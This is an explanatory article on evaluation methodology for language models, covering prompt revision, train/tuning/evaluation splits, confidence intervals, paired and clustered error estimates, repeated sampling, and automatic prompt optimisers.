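In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline service desk, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated the performance of leading agents by nearly 50%. Performance was measured by whether an agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task, so one spoiled attempt was enough to fail it. These are all tests of agents, which have more parts that can break than simple question-and-answer tests do. But the simple tests can break too, as Karmakar and Chatterjee's first-character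 grader showed.

### Two failures and a revision

Say the pilot of the date test gives two correct answers and three failures.

For 3 March to 17 March 2025, the model answers 15, but the answer key has 14. The model's working shows that it counted both dates. The word "between" allows this, and would also allow 13, which counts neither date. So the model misread the task because the instruction was ambiguous.

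For the number of days from 12 January 1999 to 5 June 2003, the model's reply ends with "1,605 days, or about 4 years and 5 months". The answer is right but counts as unparseable because the grading program takes the last number, which is 5.

For 1 February to 1 March 1900, the model answers 29 and the key has 28. The model's working treats 1900 as a leap year because it is divisible by four, but 1900 wasn't a leap year. The error therefore came from the calendar calculation and not from a misreading of the question. The evaluator could not have known this from the number alone, because counting both dates, as in the first failure, would also give 29.

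The evaluator repairs the first two failures one at a time. If both changes went in together and the results got worse, it would be hard to tell which one had done the damage. A log of the changes might look like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Correct, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | None | 2 |
| 2 | Added a counting rule | The model counted both dates | 3 |
| 3 | Gave the answer its own line and had the grader look for it | The grader read 5 where the answer was 1,605 | 4 |

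Version 3 of the prompt reads:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Work out how many days there are between the two dates below. Count the second date but not the first. |
| Item | 3 March 2025, 17 March 2025 |
| Output format | Put the number of days alone on the last line, after the word "Answer:". |

The rise from two correct answers to four is weak evidence that version 3 is better, because five items are too few to compare prompts or models. The transcripts are better evidence. If the model's working now follows the counting rule and the grader now picks up the 1,605, both faults are gone. Replies can vary from run to run, so the evaluator should repeat each item a few times before concluding that they are. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generated five answers per question, both while refining their methods and in the final test.

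The Network wants evaluators to record every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the results changed. It also wants them to list the settings they tried and dropped, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. AISI has its researchers report changes that didn't help as well as those that did, partly to save colleagues from repeating them. A full record also shows outsiders how many versions of the prompt the evaluator tried, which matters because a score deserves more suspicion when the prompt was picked from many candidates.

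AISI's checklist calls for a baseline, and the plain first draft, version 1, is a natural choice. Running it alongside version 3 on a larger set of items shows how much the revisions helped.

### When a clarification gives away the answer

The model still gets one of the five pilot items wrong. Adding "Remember that 1900 was not a leap year" to the prompt would probably fix this, but it would also supply part of what the test is supposed to measure, because the written statement says that the model has to work without reference material. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the extreme case of a prompt that contains the correct answer. It will get 100%, but that score doesn't show how the model handles questions it hasn't seen.

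A hint still gives away part of the skill being tested when it is worded more generally. "A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400" mentions no particular item, but it gives the model half of the skill. The same sentence would be fine in a test of counting alone, so whether it belongs in the prompt depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. An evaluator can decide halfway through to measure only counting, but then has to report the score as a measure of counting alone.

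An evaluator can check a sentence in the prompt by asking whether they could have written it before seeing any of the model's mistakes. The counting rule passes because the items have no single right answer without it, so a careful evaluator would have put it in the first draft. The sentence about 1900 fails because nobody would think to write it except in response to that one error.

A sentence such as "Watch out for leap years" is harder to judge. It mentions a likely source of error without explaining how to avoid it, and would help a model that can apply the leap-year rule but doesn't always do so without a reminder. The warning is probably acceptable in a test of the most a model can do, but makes less sense in a test of how well the model serves ordinary users, who won't think to add it.

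NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the AI 800-2 draft, had a related problem with rules. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that a prompt state all the rules the evaluator will enforce, and no others. CAISI now puts these rules in labelled blocks and avoids putting hints there.

One of its examples comes from CVE-Bench, in which an agent must attack a program through a known security flaw. The old prompt banned the agent from looking up further details of the flaw online and limited it to the information, files and machines provided. CAISI decided this was too broad, because human researchers often download a program's source code to study it. The new rule allows such downloads but still bans published analyses of the flaw and ready-made attack code. A second new rule requires the agent to use the flaw described, so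 crashing the target some other way counts as a failure.

Both rules clarify what counts as success. The first also gives a small hint, because telling an agent it may download the source code suggests a sensible place to start. The hint seems hard to avoid here, since an agent that followed the old rule would not have used a legitimate method, and its score would have understated its ability.

### Keeping three sets of items apart

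The evaluator has now read five items closely and rewritten the prompt around them, so those items can't contribute to the reported score. The Network recommends splitting the data into three sets with no items in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the replies |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the items | Comparing versions of the prompt and settings |
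| Evaluation | 20–30% of the items | The reported score, once tuning is over |

For the date test, this could mean 5, 220 and 75 items. Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. If a benchmark comes without a split, they should make one and explain how they did it. The Network calls refining a prompt on the data that produces the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

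For example, suppose the evaluator had kept the sentence about 1900. It would raise the score on the five exploratory items by 20 percentage points, because one of them is about that year, but it might have almost no effect on the other 295. Including the five items in the final score would then count a fix made for those items as if it were the model's ability.

The exploratory and tuning sets have to be separate for a similar reason. Version 3 was written in response to errors on the five pilot items, so it has an unfair advantage over version 1 on those items. The tuning set allows a fairer comparison. But the winner's score on the tuning set is also likely to be too high, because the evaluator used that set to choose it, and only items that played no part in the choice can correct for this.

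Near-copies, or questions about the same passage of text, belong in the same set. If the tuning set has a question about 1 February to 1 March 1900 and the evaluation set has one about 2 February to 2 March 1900, a hint written for the first will help with the second, even though the sets have no items in common. AISI's protocol lists avoiding this kind of data leakage among its basic standards.

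Keeping the sets separate matters more than the exact percentages. In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. The percentages resemble the splits people use to train machine-learning models, which need a lot of data. An evaluator who only wants to choose between three wordings of a date question needs much less. Using 100 items for tuning would leave 195 for evaluation instead of 75 and make the reported score a good deal more precise.

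Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also used three sets, but for slightly different purposes. They took solved examples for few-shot prompts from the training set, refined their methods on the validation set, and obtained the final result from the test set. A zero-shot test does not require the training set.

The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that a hosted model's results roughly match the scores its developer published, but the set is too small to do this well. The check is meant to catch degraded models, since a hosting company may, for instance, store a model's parameters at lower precision or give it a shorter context. If the published score is 70%, an undegraded model would get at least three of five items right about 84% of the time, and a model degraded to 50% would still do so half the time. Five items can reveal a completely broken model, but detecting subtler degradation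 requires the tuning set.

Some faults appear only in the final run. For example, a few of the 75 evaluation items may be longer than anything in the other two sets, and the replies to them may hit the output limit. The Network advises evaluators to document such a problem, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they did. Evaluators can reasonably raise the limit and rerun, as long as they do so for every model in the comparison. But if they reword the prompt because of wrong answers on those items, the evaluation set becomes a second tuning set, and they need new items for the reported score.

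## What a small sample can say about the difference between two models

Suppose an evaluator has settled on a prompt and runs models A and B on the same 20 items. A gets 14 right and B gets 11, a lead of 15 percentage points for A, but B could easily have come out ahead on another 20 items of the same kind.

Statisticians have long known how to estimate the error that comes from a small sample, but people who test language models often don't estimate it. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

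### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that the evaluator could have asked. The evaluator wants the model's average over the whole pool, and the score on the sample is an estimate of it. The standard error is the typical distance between the two. For items marked right or wrong, a score of p on n items has a standard error of

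SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 points, for model A and about 11 points for model B. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for A runs from 50% to 90%. The 95% describes the method. If people repeated the study in the same way many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*). The error bars in AI developers' charts mostly show one standard error in each direction, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling them gives roughly a 95% interval.

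The interval covers only random variation in which items were chosen for the test and any randomness in the model's answers. A faulty grader, an unsuitable template, or reporting whichever prompt scored best can push the score well outside it.

### The error in a difference

If the two scores are independent, their errors combine like this:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

On the 20 items, A leads by 15 points, and the 95% interval for that lead is 15 plus or minus 30, or about −15 to +45. These data are compatible with B being much better than A, and with A being better by an even larger margin.

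Suppose that the models are equally good and each has a 60% chance of getting any item right. An evaluator who declared a winner whenever their totals on 20 items differed by three or more would wrongly declare one in about 40% of comparisons.

People often check whether the two models' separate intervals overlap, which is a stricter test than checking whether the interval for the difference excludes zero. In the invented evaluation with 1,000 questions, A scored 70% (interval 67.2 to 72.8) and B scored 65% (62.0 to 68.0). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.9 to 9.1 points, excludes zero.

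### Comparing item by item

Both models answered the same 20 items, and the calculation above ignores this. Some items are easy for both models and some are hard for both, so part of the luck in the choice of items affects both scores equally and cancels out. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the marks item by item. Say they came out like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
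| A right | 9 | 5 |
| A wrong | 2 | 4 |

The models got the same mark on 13 items, which don't help us decide which is better. Of the seven items where they disagreed, A won five. McNemar's test calculates the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. This equals the chance that seven tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2. Of the 128 possible sequences of tosses, 58 do, so the p-value is 0.45. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

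No other arrangement of the marks would make 14 against 11 significant. The best case for A is that it got every item right that B did. The models would then disagree on three items, all in A's favour, and three coin tosses land the same way one time in four. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements. If there are six, seven or eight, all of them must favour A. If there are nine, one can favour B.

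There is also a paired standard error. If the models disagree on a share d of the items and their scores differ by D, it is

SE = √((d − D²) / n)

Here d is 0.35 and D is 0.15, which gives an interval of −10 to +40 instead of −15 to +45. Pairing narrows the interval more when the models disagree on fewer questions. If A and B disagreed on 20% of the 1,000 questions, the interval for A's five-point lead would shrink from plus or minus 4.1 points to plus or minus 2.8. Pairing needs no extra model calls, but it needs each item's marks, which many published comparisons leave out.

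### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how many items it will take to find a difference of a given size. The calculation requires the smallest difference worth finding (D), a significance threshold (usually 5%) and the power, which is the chance that the test will detect the difference if it exists (usually 80%). For these usual values,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / D²

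where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. For paired marks V is d − D², and for independent ones it is p(1 − p) for one model plus the same for the other. These are the approximate numbers of items when the weaker model's true score is 60%:

| True difference | Unpaired, per model | Paired, models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 620 |
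| 3 points | 4,130 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 9,330 | 3,920 |

The 20% disagreement rate is a reasonable assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that V for a paired comparison is usually close to p(1 − p). For scores of 60% and 65%, that means a disagreement rate of about 23%, which raises the number of items needed from 620 to about 740. The evaluator can get a better estimate by counting how often these two models disagree on the tuning set.

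Miller works through a similar example for a three-point difference, arrives at 969 questions, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. However, Miller also assumes that chance plays no part in the models' answers. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the 1,740 in the table is more realistic, so a target of 1,000 is not excessive.

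Many benchmarks are much smaller than this. For a benchmark of 100 items, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends an evaluation set of only 20 to 30. Two models that disagree on 20% of items would disagree on about six out of 30, and one model would have to be right on all six for the difference to be significant. A true five-point difference between them would be significant less than one time in ten. On 20 items the models would typically disagree on four, and even if one model were right on all four, the difference would not be significant.

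A 100-item benchmark is too small to use for both tuning a prompt and comparing models. Even if the evaluator reads only five items, skips the tuning and scores the other 95, the interval for the difference between two models is about plus or minus 9 points, and the test can reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more. That is enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one. If two models are close, the evaluator can report only that the benchmark can't distinguish them, not that they are equally good.

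### Error bars on small sets

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal curve. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent marks follows this curve closely, but with few items the match can be poor. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as though the result were certain. For 19 out of 20, the interval extends to 105%.

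Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests for each one at sizes from 3 to 100 items. Intervals labelled 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing items from the results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

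For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the score. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 48% to 85% for A's 14 out of 20, where the usual formula gave 50% to 90%. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower in this case, but it contains the true accuracy more often because it sits closer to 50%. The Bayesian method treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand and updates on the marks, and for 20 out of 20 it gives almost the same interval.

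At 100 items, the usual formula's intervals miss the true score 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which is a fairly mild fault. The fault is worse on very small sets and for scores near 0% or 100%, and strong models now score near 100% on many older tests. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well on large sets, so I see no reason to keep the usual formula for a single score.

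The best method for a paired difference is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that an older method, by Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. The Bonett-Price method adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of items, then applies the paired formula. On the 20 items, the 5 and 2 become 6 and 3 out of 22, and the interval is about −12 to +40 percentage points. For the p-value, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test that counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, because the ordinary version is too cautious on small samples. This lowers the p-value from 0.45 to 0.29, which is still not statistically significant.

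Both papers warn against the bootstrap on small samples. In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong marks, no bootstrap interval reached its stated coverage, even at 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but it is three times the size of a five-item pilot.

All these methods assume that the marks are correct. When a language model does the grading, a slight bias towards one model's style can produce a statistically significant difference that isn't real. High agreement between the grader and human markers does surprisingly little to prevent this. For ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. For right-or-wrong marks, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't eliminate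 it. Researchers can correct both the estimate and its error bars by having people mark a random subset and measuring how their marks differ from the grader's.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far also assume that the items are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage is likely to answer several of them wrong. Ten questions on each of ten passages therefore give less information than 100 unrelated questions.

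Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much the marks within a group rise and fall together. These are results for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

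The clustered standard error on DROP is three times the usual one, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H the correction hardly matters, and an evaluator can't tell how much it will matter on a given test without doing the calculation.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. Evaluators would rather know a test's error before they pay for the test, and Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked whether a value of ρ from earlier results can predict it.

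One check used GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic problems in which each problem pattern has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of the score from one draw to the next was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different patterns, and 9.2 points when they came from ten patterns with ten variants each. A preliminary run on 15 other questions gave an estimate of 0.74 for ρ, from which the textbook formula predicted that the error would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of patterns, while the draws used a good part of a small pool. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

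The other check needed no preliminary run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the results of earlier systems are public. Using ten of those systems, Qiu predicted the typical increase in error for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Here ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Individual systems differed a good deal from the typical one, so the method is better for planning a test than for putting error bars on a particular result.

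Planning matters most when there are few groups, because the test results may not reveal the problem. Qiu estimated the error afterwards by resampling whole projects from the results. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Widening the ordinary intervals by a factor based on earlier systems brought coverage back to about 95%.

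### Asking the same question again

A model that gives different answers to the same question adds another source of error. With K answers to each of n items, the variance of the score is

(variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

Repeating the questions reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't add new questions to the sample.

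For the same reason, error bars based only on the spread between repeated runs are too narrow. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a command line, for using such bars. They show how much the score would vary if the same model took the same test again, but not how much it would vary with a different sample of questions. They are therefore adequate only for claims about the model's performance on the questions tested.

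Repeats are most useful together with pairing. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be significant for two typical models with scores around 50%:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
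| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work so well together because models of similar overall ability tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing removes the variation due to this shared difficulty, and averaging removes the chance variation in the answers, which is usually most of what remains.

Setting the temperature to zero removes this chance without repeated runs, but it may not make the score more precise. McKinney and colleagues list temperature among the settings that evaluators can use to minimise randomness, whereas Miller advises against lowering it for that purpose and has the better argument. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of being right are again spread evenly. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero. If the model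 answers once, the variance per question is 1/4 with or without the change, but at temperature zero averaging over repeats can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern in data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the total error was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Temperature zero is still the right setting for testing a product that will run at temperature zero.

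It doesn't even guarantee identical replies. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can matter. In msuiche's example in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences are minute, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Everything after that token may then be different.

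When the AI company Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model, it got 80 different replies, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. Its analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), concludes that the main cause of such variation is the changing load on the provider's servers, which an outside evaluator can't control.

Two answers can be worded differently and still get the same mark. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that accuracy changes by a few points between repeated runs with fixed settings. The changes are largest for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over their long working. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports double-digit swings at temperature zero. Both papers rely partly on the same 2024 work by Atil and colleagues, so the larger figure probably describes the worst cases.

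Three runs improve the average, but measuring how much the model varies between runs takes more runs than most people do. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) used 50 and gives a formula by which the estimated standard deviation is then off by about 10%. With three runs, it is off by about 50%.

### Many comparisons at once

A table of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 differences would still be significant at the 5% level, so a reader who searches a table for significant differences will tend to find some.

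Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper about a software library of the same name, re-analysed the MMLU scores of nine models from 2024. There were 36 pairs, and Chandrahas corrected for them with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points |
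|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |

The three gaps that failed, more than a third of the total, did so narrowly on a test with 14,042 questions. By the unpaired formula, each has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03 on its own and falls short only after the correction. Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent because the marks for individual questions weren't public, and calls the count of three an upper bound. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for these models, pairing would halve the variance and all three gaps would probably pass. The result mainly shows how much information is lost when developers publish only totals. Even a statistically significant gap of about one point is no larger than the change that a paraphrase of the prompt can cause.

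A small 2026 project ran into most of these problems at once. Its members, who were on an AI safety training course, had five days to find out whether rewording a prompt changes how honest, persuasive or sycophantic a model is. They tested 14 models with 26 variations of each prompt. To keep this feasible, they used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, and ran each variation four times and each original 20 times.

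Most of the results were inconclusive, as the group reported. Running each of two prompts four times gives eight marks per model and variation. If a model is honest half the time, the interval for a change from the original is roughly plus or minus 38 points, and that reflects only the randomness in the answers. More repeats would have narrowed the interval, but the findings would still have been about two prompts. Running eight base prompts once each would have taken the same number of runs per variation and covered four times as many situations.

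With 14 models, 26 variations and three tests, there were also 1,092 possible comparisons, of which about 55 would look significant even if rewording had no effect. One pattern stood out: presenting the situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The group warned that singling out one of so many combinations could be cherry-picking. The effect seemed weaker in more capable models, but that trend depended largely on a few weak ones. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis to check in a new test with more base prompts.

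### Impressions from a few replies

People also compare models by reading a few replies from each and noticing that one seems wordier, more cautious or more careful in its reasoning. These impressions are estimates from a small sample too, but they rarely have error bars because people don't usually write them down as numbers.

A model that refuses 30% of requests will refuse none of five about 17% of the time. If all five replies show careful reasoning, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share runs from 57% to 100%. Suppose four of A's five replies contain a warning and only one of B's does. If the two models were equally likely to include a warning, five warnings among ten replies would still split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

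An impression is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the reader didn't decide in advance what to look for. Length, tone, structure, hedging and humour can all differ by chance. With ten independent features and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Impressions of how well a model reasons are also unreliable because a fluent explanation can end in a wrong answer.

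Reading a few replies, as in a pilot, is still the right way to find faults. One reply cut off in mid-sentence proves that truncation happens, but it is very weak evidence of how often it happens or whether it happens more to A than to B.

To test an impression of how two models differ, the evaluator has to turn it into a measurement. "A is more cautious" might become "the reply contains a warning that the user didn't ask for". Somebody who doesn't know which model wrote which reply counts these warnings in replies to new items, and the evaluator compares the two models' counts item by item. Evaluators can also count features at scale. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts for refusals, faults in tool use and characteristic ways of failing. For a feature that appears in about half the replies, even 100 replies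 leave a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points.

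## Having a stronger model rewrite the prompt

After a pilot, an evaluator can ask another language model to improve the prompt. The target model, the one under test, often scores higher with the new prompt. This may be because it makes the task clearer, or because it does part of the task for the model.

### A single rewrite

The simplest method is to ask the rewriter model once, giving it the draft, a description of the task and perhaps some replies that went wrong. It then returns a new version. *TextResNet* (2026), a method for improving systems built from several model calls, includes a typical request, with slots for the prompt's role, its current text and a batch of failures, along with notes on what the target saw and what it should have done. The rewriter has to find patterns across the batch and write a prompt that is "stricter than the original" and prevents those failures on all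 future inputs.

That request suits somebody building a product but not an evaluator, because it gives the rewriter no reason to treat an ambiguous instruction differently from a gap in the target's knowledge. In the date test, a rewriter that saw the three pilot failures would probably add both a counting rule and the rule for leap years. The evaluator's request should therefore include the written statement of what the test measures, and say that the new version may clarify the task and the answer format but may not add facts, methods or solved examples. Any failures shown in the request should come from the exploratory or tuning items.

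Anthropic added a prompt improver to its developer console in 2024, and OpenAI and Google have offered similar tools. These tools are meant for application developers, who welcome a method or example added to the prompt if it makes the product work better. An evaluator therefore has to check the tools' output like any other rewrite.

A single rewrite can draw on more than a few failures. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes gathering a fixed collection of the target's runs, computing statistics over all of them and inferring one new prompt. Writing the new prompt needs no further runs of the target, but the evaluator must then test separately whether it is better.

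### Propose, score, keep

A prompt optimiser is a program that automates the cycle of rewriting and testing. Most follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a small batch of tuning items and collect the failures.
2. Give the rewriter the prompt and the failures, and ask for several new versions.
3. Score each version on a different group of tuning items.
4. Keep the best one, or the best few, and go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.
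5. Run the winner on the evaluation set, once.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used a small loop of this kind, with 100 to 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for choosing between versions. It stopped after three rounds. Step 3 uses most of the compute, since scoring ten versions on 100 items takes 1,000 runs of the target model.

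The well-known optimisers differ mainly in what the rewriter sees and which prompts survive:

| Optimiser | What the rewriter works from | What the loop keeps |
|---|---|---|
| APE (2022) | Sample inputs with their correct outputs | The instruction that scores best |
| OPRO (2023) | Earlier prompts and their scores | A list of prompts to improve on |
| TextGrad (2024) | Written criticism of the target's answers | The best prompt so far |
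| MIPROv2 (2024) | Information about the task and the data | The best pairing of an instruction with solved examples |
| GEPA (2025) | Full records of some runs, with written feedback | Every prompt that does best on at least one item |

APE and OPRO are mostly of historical interest, though APE's recipe has held up well. Both show the rewriting model which prompts did well, but not why. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) traces several optimisers on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. OPRO's rewritten prompts mostly kept the original meaning and improved slowly. An optimiser that worked from failures gained more at first by adding general guidance, but then started adding rules that fitted particular examples.

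By default, MIPROv2 adds solved examples to the prompt, so an evaluator who wants a zero-shot prompt has to use its instruction-only setting.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the optimiser that recent studies most often compare against. It is designed to avoid getting stuck on one early success. Suppose one prompt solves items 1 to 6 and another solves only items 7 and 8. An optimiser that keeps only the top scorer discards the second prompt, along with whatever made it work on those two items. GEPA keeps both. It picks the next prompt to revise at random, favouring those that score highest on more items, and it scores a revision on the full selection set only if the revision beats its parent on a small batch. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this way of choosing raised the average gain from 6 points to 12.

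These are the averages over six tasks for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 57.1 |
| MIPROv2, with solved examples | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 65.2 |

Over 40% of GEPA's gain comes from one task, HotpotQA, where the system searches for documents twice before answering. The score rose from 38 to 69. The starting prompt for the second search named the two inputs and told the model to "produce the fields query", without explaining what the query was for. GEPA's version explained that the first search had usually covered only part of the question and that the new query should look for the missing part. A competent person would have written that in the first draft. If the comparison had started from a decent prompt, much of this gain might disappear.

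Simpler loops can do about as well. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) returns to APE's method, which shows the rewriter some random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average of 61.1 with 55% fewer runs. Results varied by task, with GEPA six points ahead on HotpotQA and the simple loop five points ahead on a fact-checking task. Chen had enlarged the search on the fact-checking task after a smaller one did badly, and with that first result the simple loop's average would have been 59.6. Each figure comes from a single run, so the comparison can't settle which optimiser is better, but it does show that most of the gain doesn't require a complex one. It doesn't require a stronger rewriter either, because each model in Chen's experiment wrote its own prompts.

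### Why the loops work

TextGrad's name comes from an analogy with neural network training, which calculates a gradient showing how to change each parameter to reduce the network's error. A "textual gradient" optimiser uses a model to describe how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce the improved answer, and edits the prompt accordingly.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gradient analogy explains the gains. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both rewriter and target on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. If feedback worked like a gradient, false feedback would push the prompt in the wrong direction. They told the optimiser that wrong answers were correct and found no significant drop in the final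 scores. However, they could have missed a small drop, because their main comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a large one.

Ten passes through the same 30 training questions also did no better on those questions than one pass. When the questions came with wrong answers, the resulting prompts did not get the model to give those answers. The optimiser evidently learned little from individual questions. The researchers think it mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping the reply short enough to avoid the length limit, and not giving up with "unknown".

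They also tried rewriting without any test items. Asking the model to rephrase the prompt produced no significant gain, but asking it to improve the prompt raised scores on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback from test items added more on the arithmetic and the liar puzzles. For measurement, a rewriter that never sees the test items has one clear advantage: it can't copy anything from them into the prompt.

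General advice of this kind helps most when the draft prompt works badly for the target model. In Yi, Khang and Park (2025), *ZERA*, an optimiser that criticises replies under eight headings, such as completeness and conciseness, raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, from 34.1% to 92.6%. The model's developer had reported 95.1% with eight worked examples, so the model already had the ability, and an evaluator who relied on the plain prompt would have badly underestimated it. GPT-4o's score fell slightly, from 95.8% to 95.3%, so optimisation reduced Llama's deficit from 62 points to less than three.

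Rewriting the prompt gains less with recent models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) compared optimised prompts with the plain one on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. On 190 hard science questions from GPQA, every version scored between 85% and 87%, and the optimiser GEPA rejected every rewrite it produced in 28 rounds. On a mathematics competition, the model got 60 out of 60. When replies were capped at 150 tokens, no optimiser could recover the lost score. The paper concludes that rewriting repairs faults in instructions and formats, but not missing knowledge or replies that get cut off.

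Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed how different types of edit relate to scores, using about 20,000 before-and-after comparisons from three optimisers. Their main analysis tested 60 links between a type of edit and a type of task, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both concerned tasks with a sequence of steps. Scores were about six points lower when the optimiser added redundant or irrelevant material, and about six points higher when it added instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning. These associations may not be causal, since an optimiser may add such text because the previous prompt was already failing.

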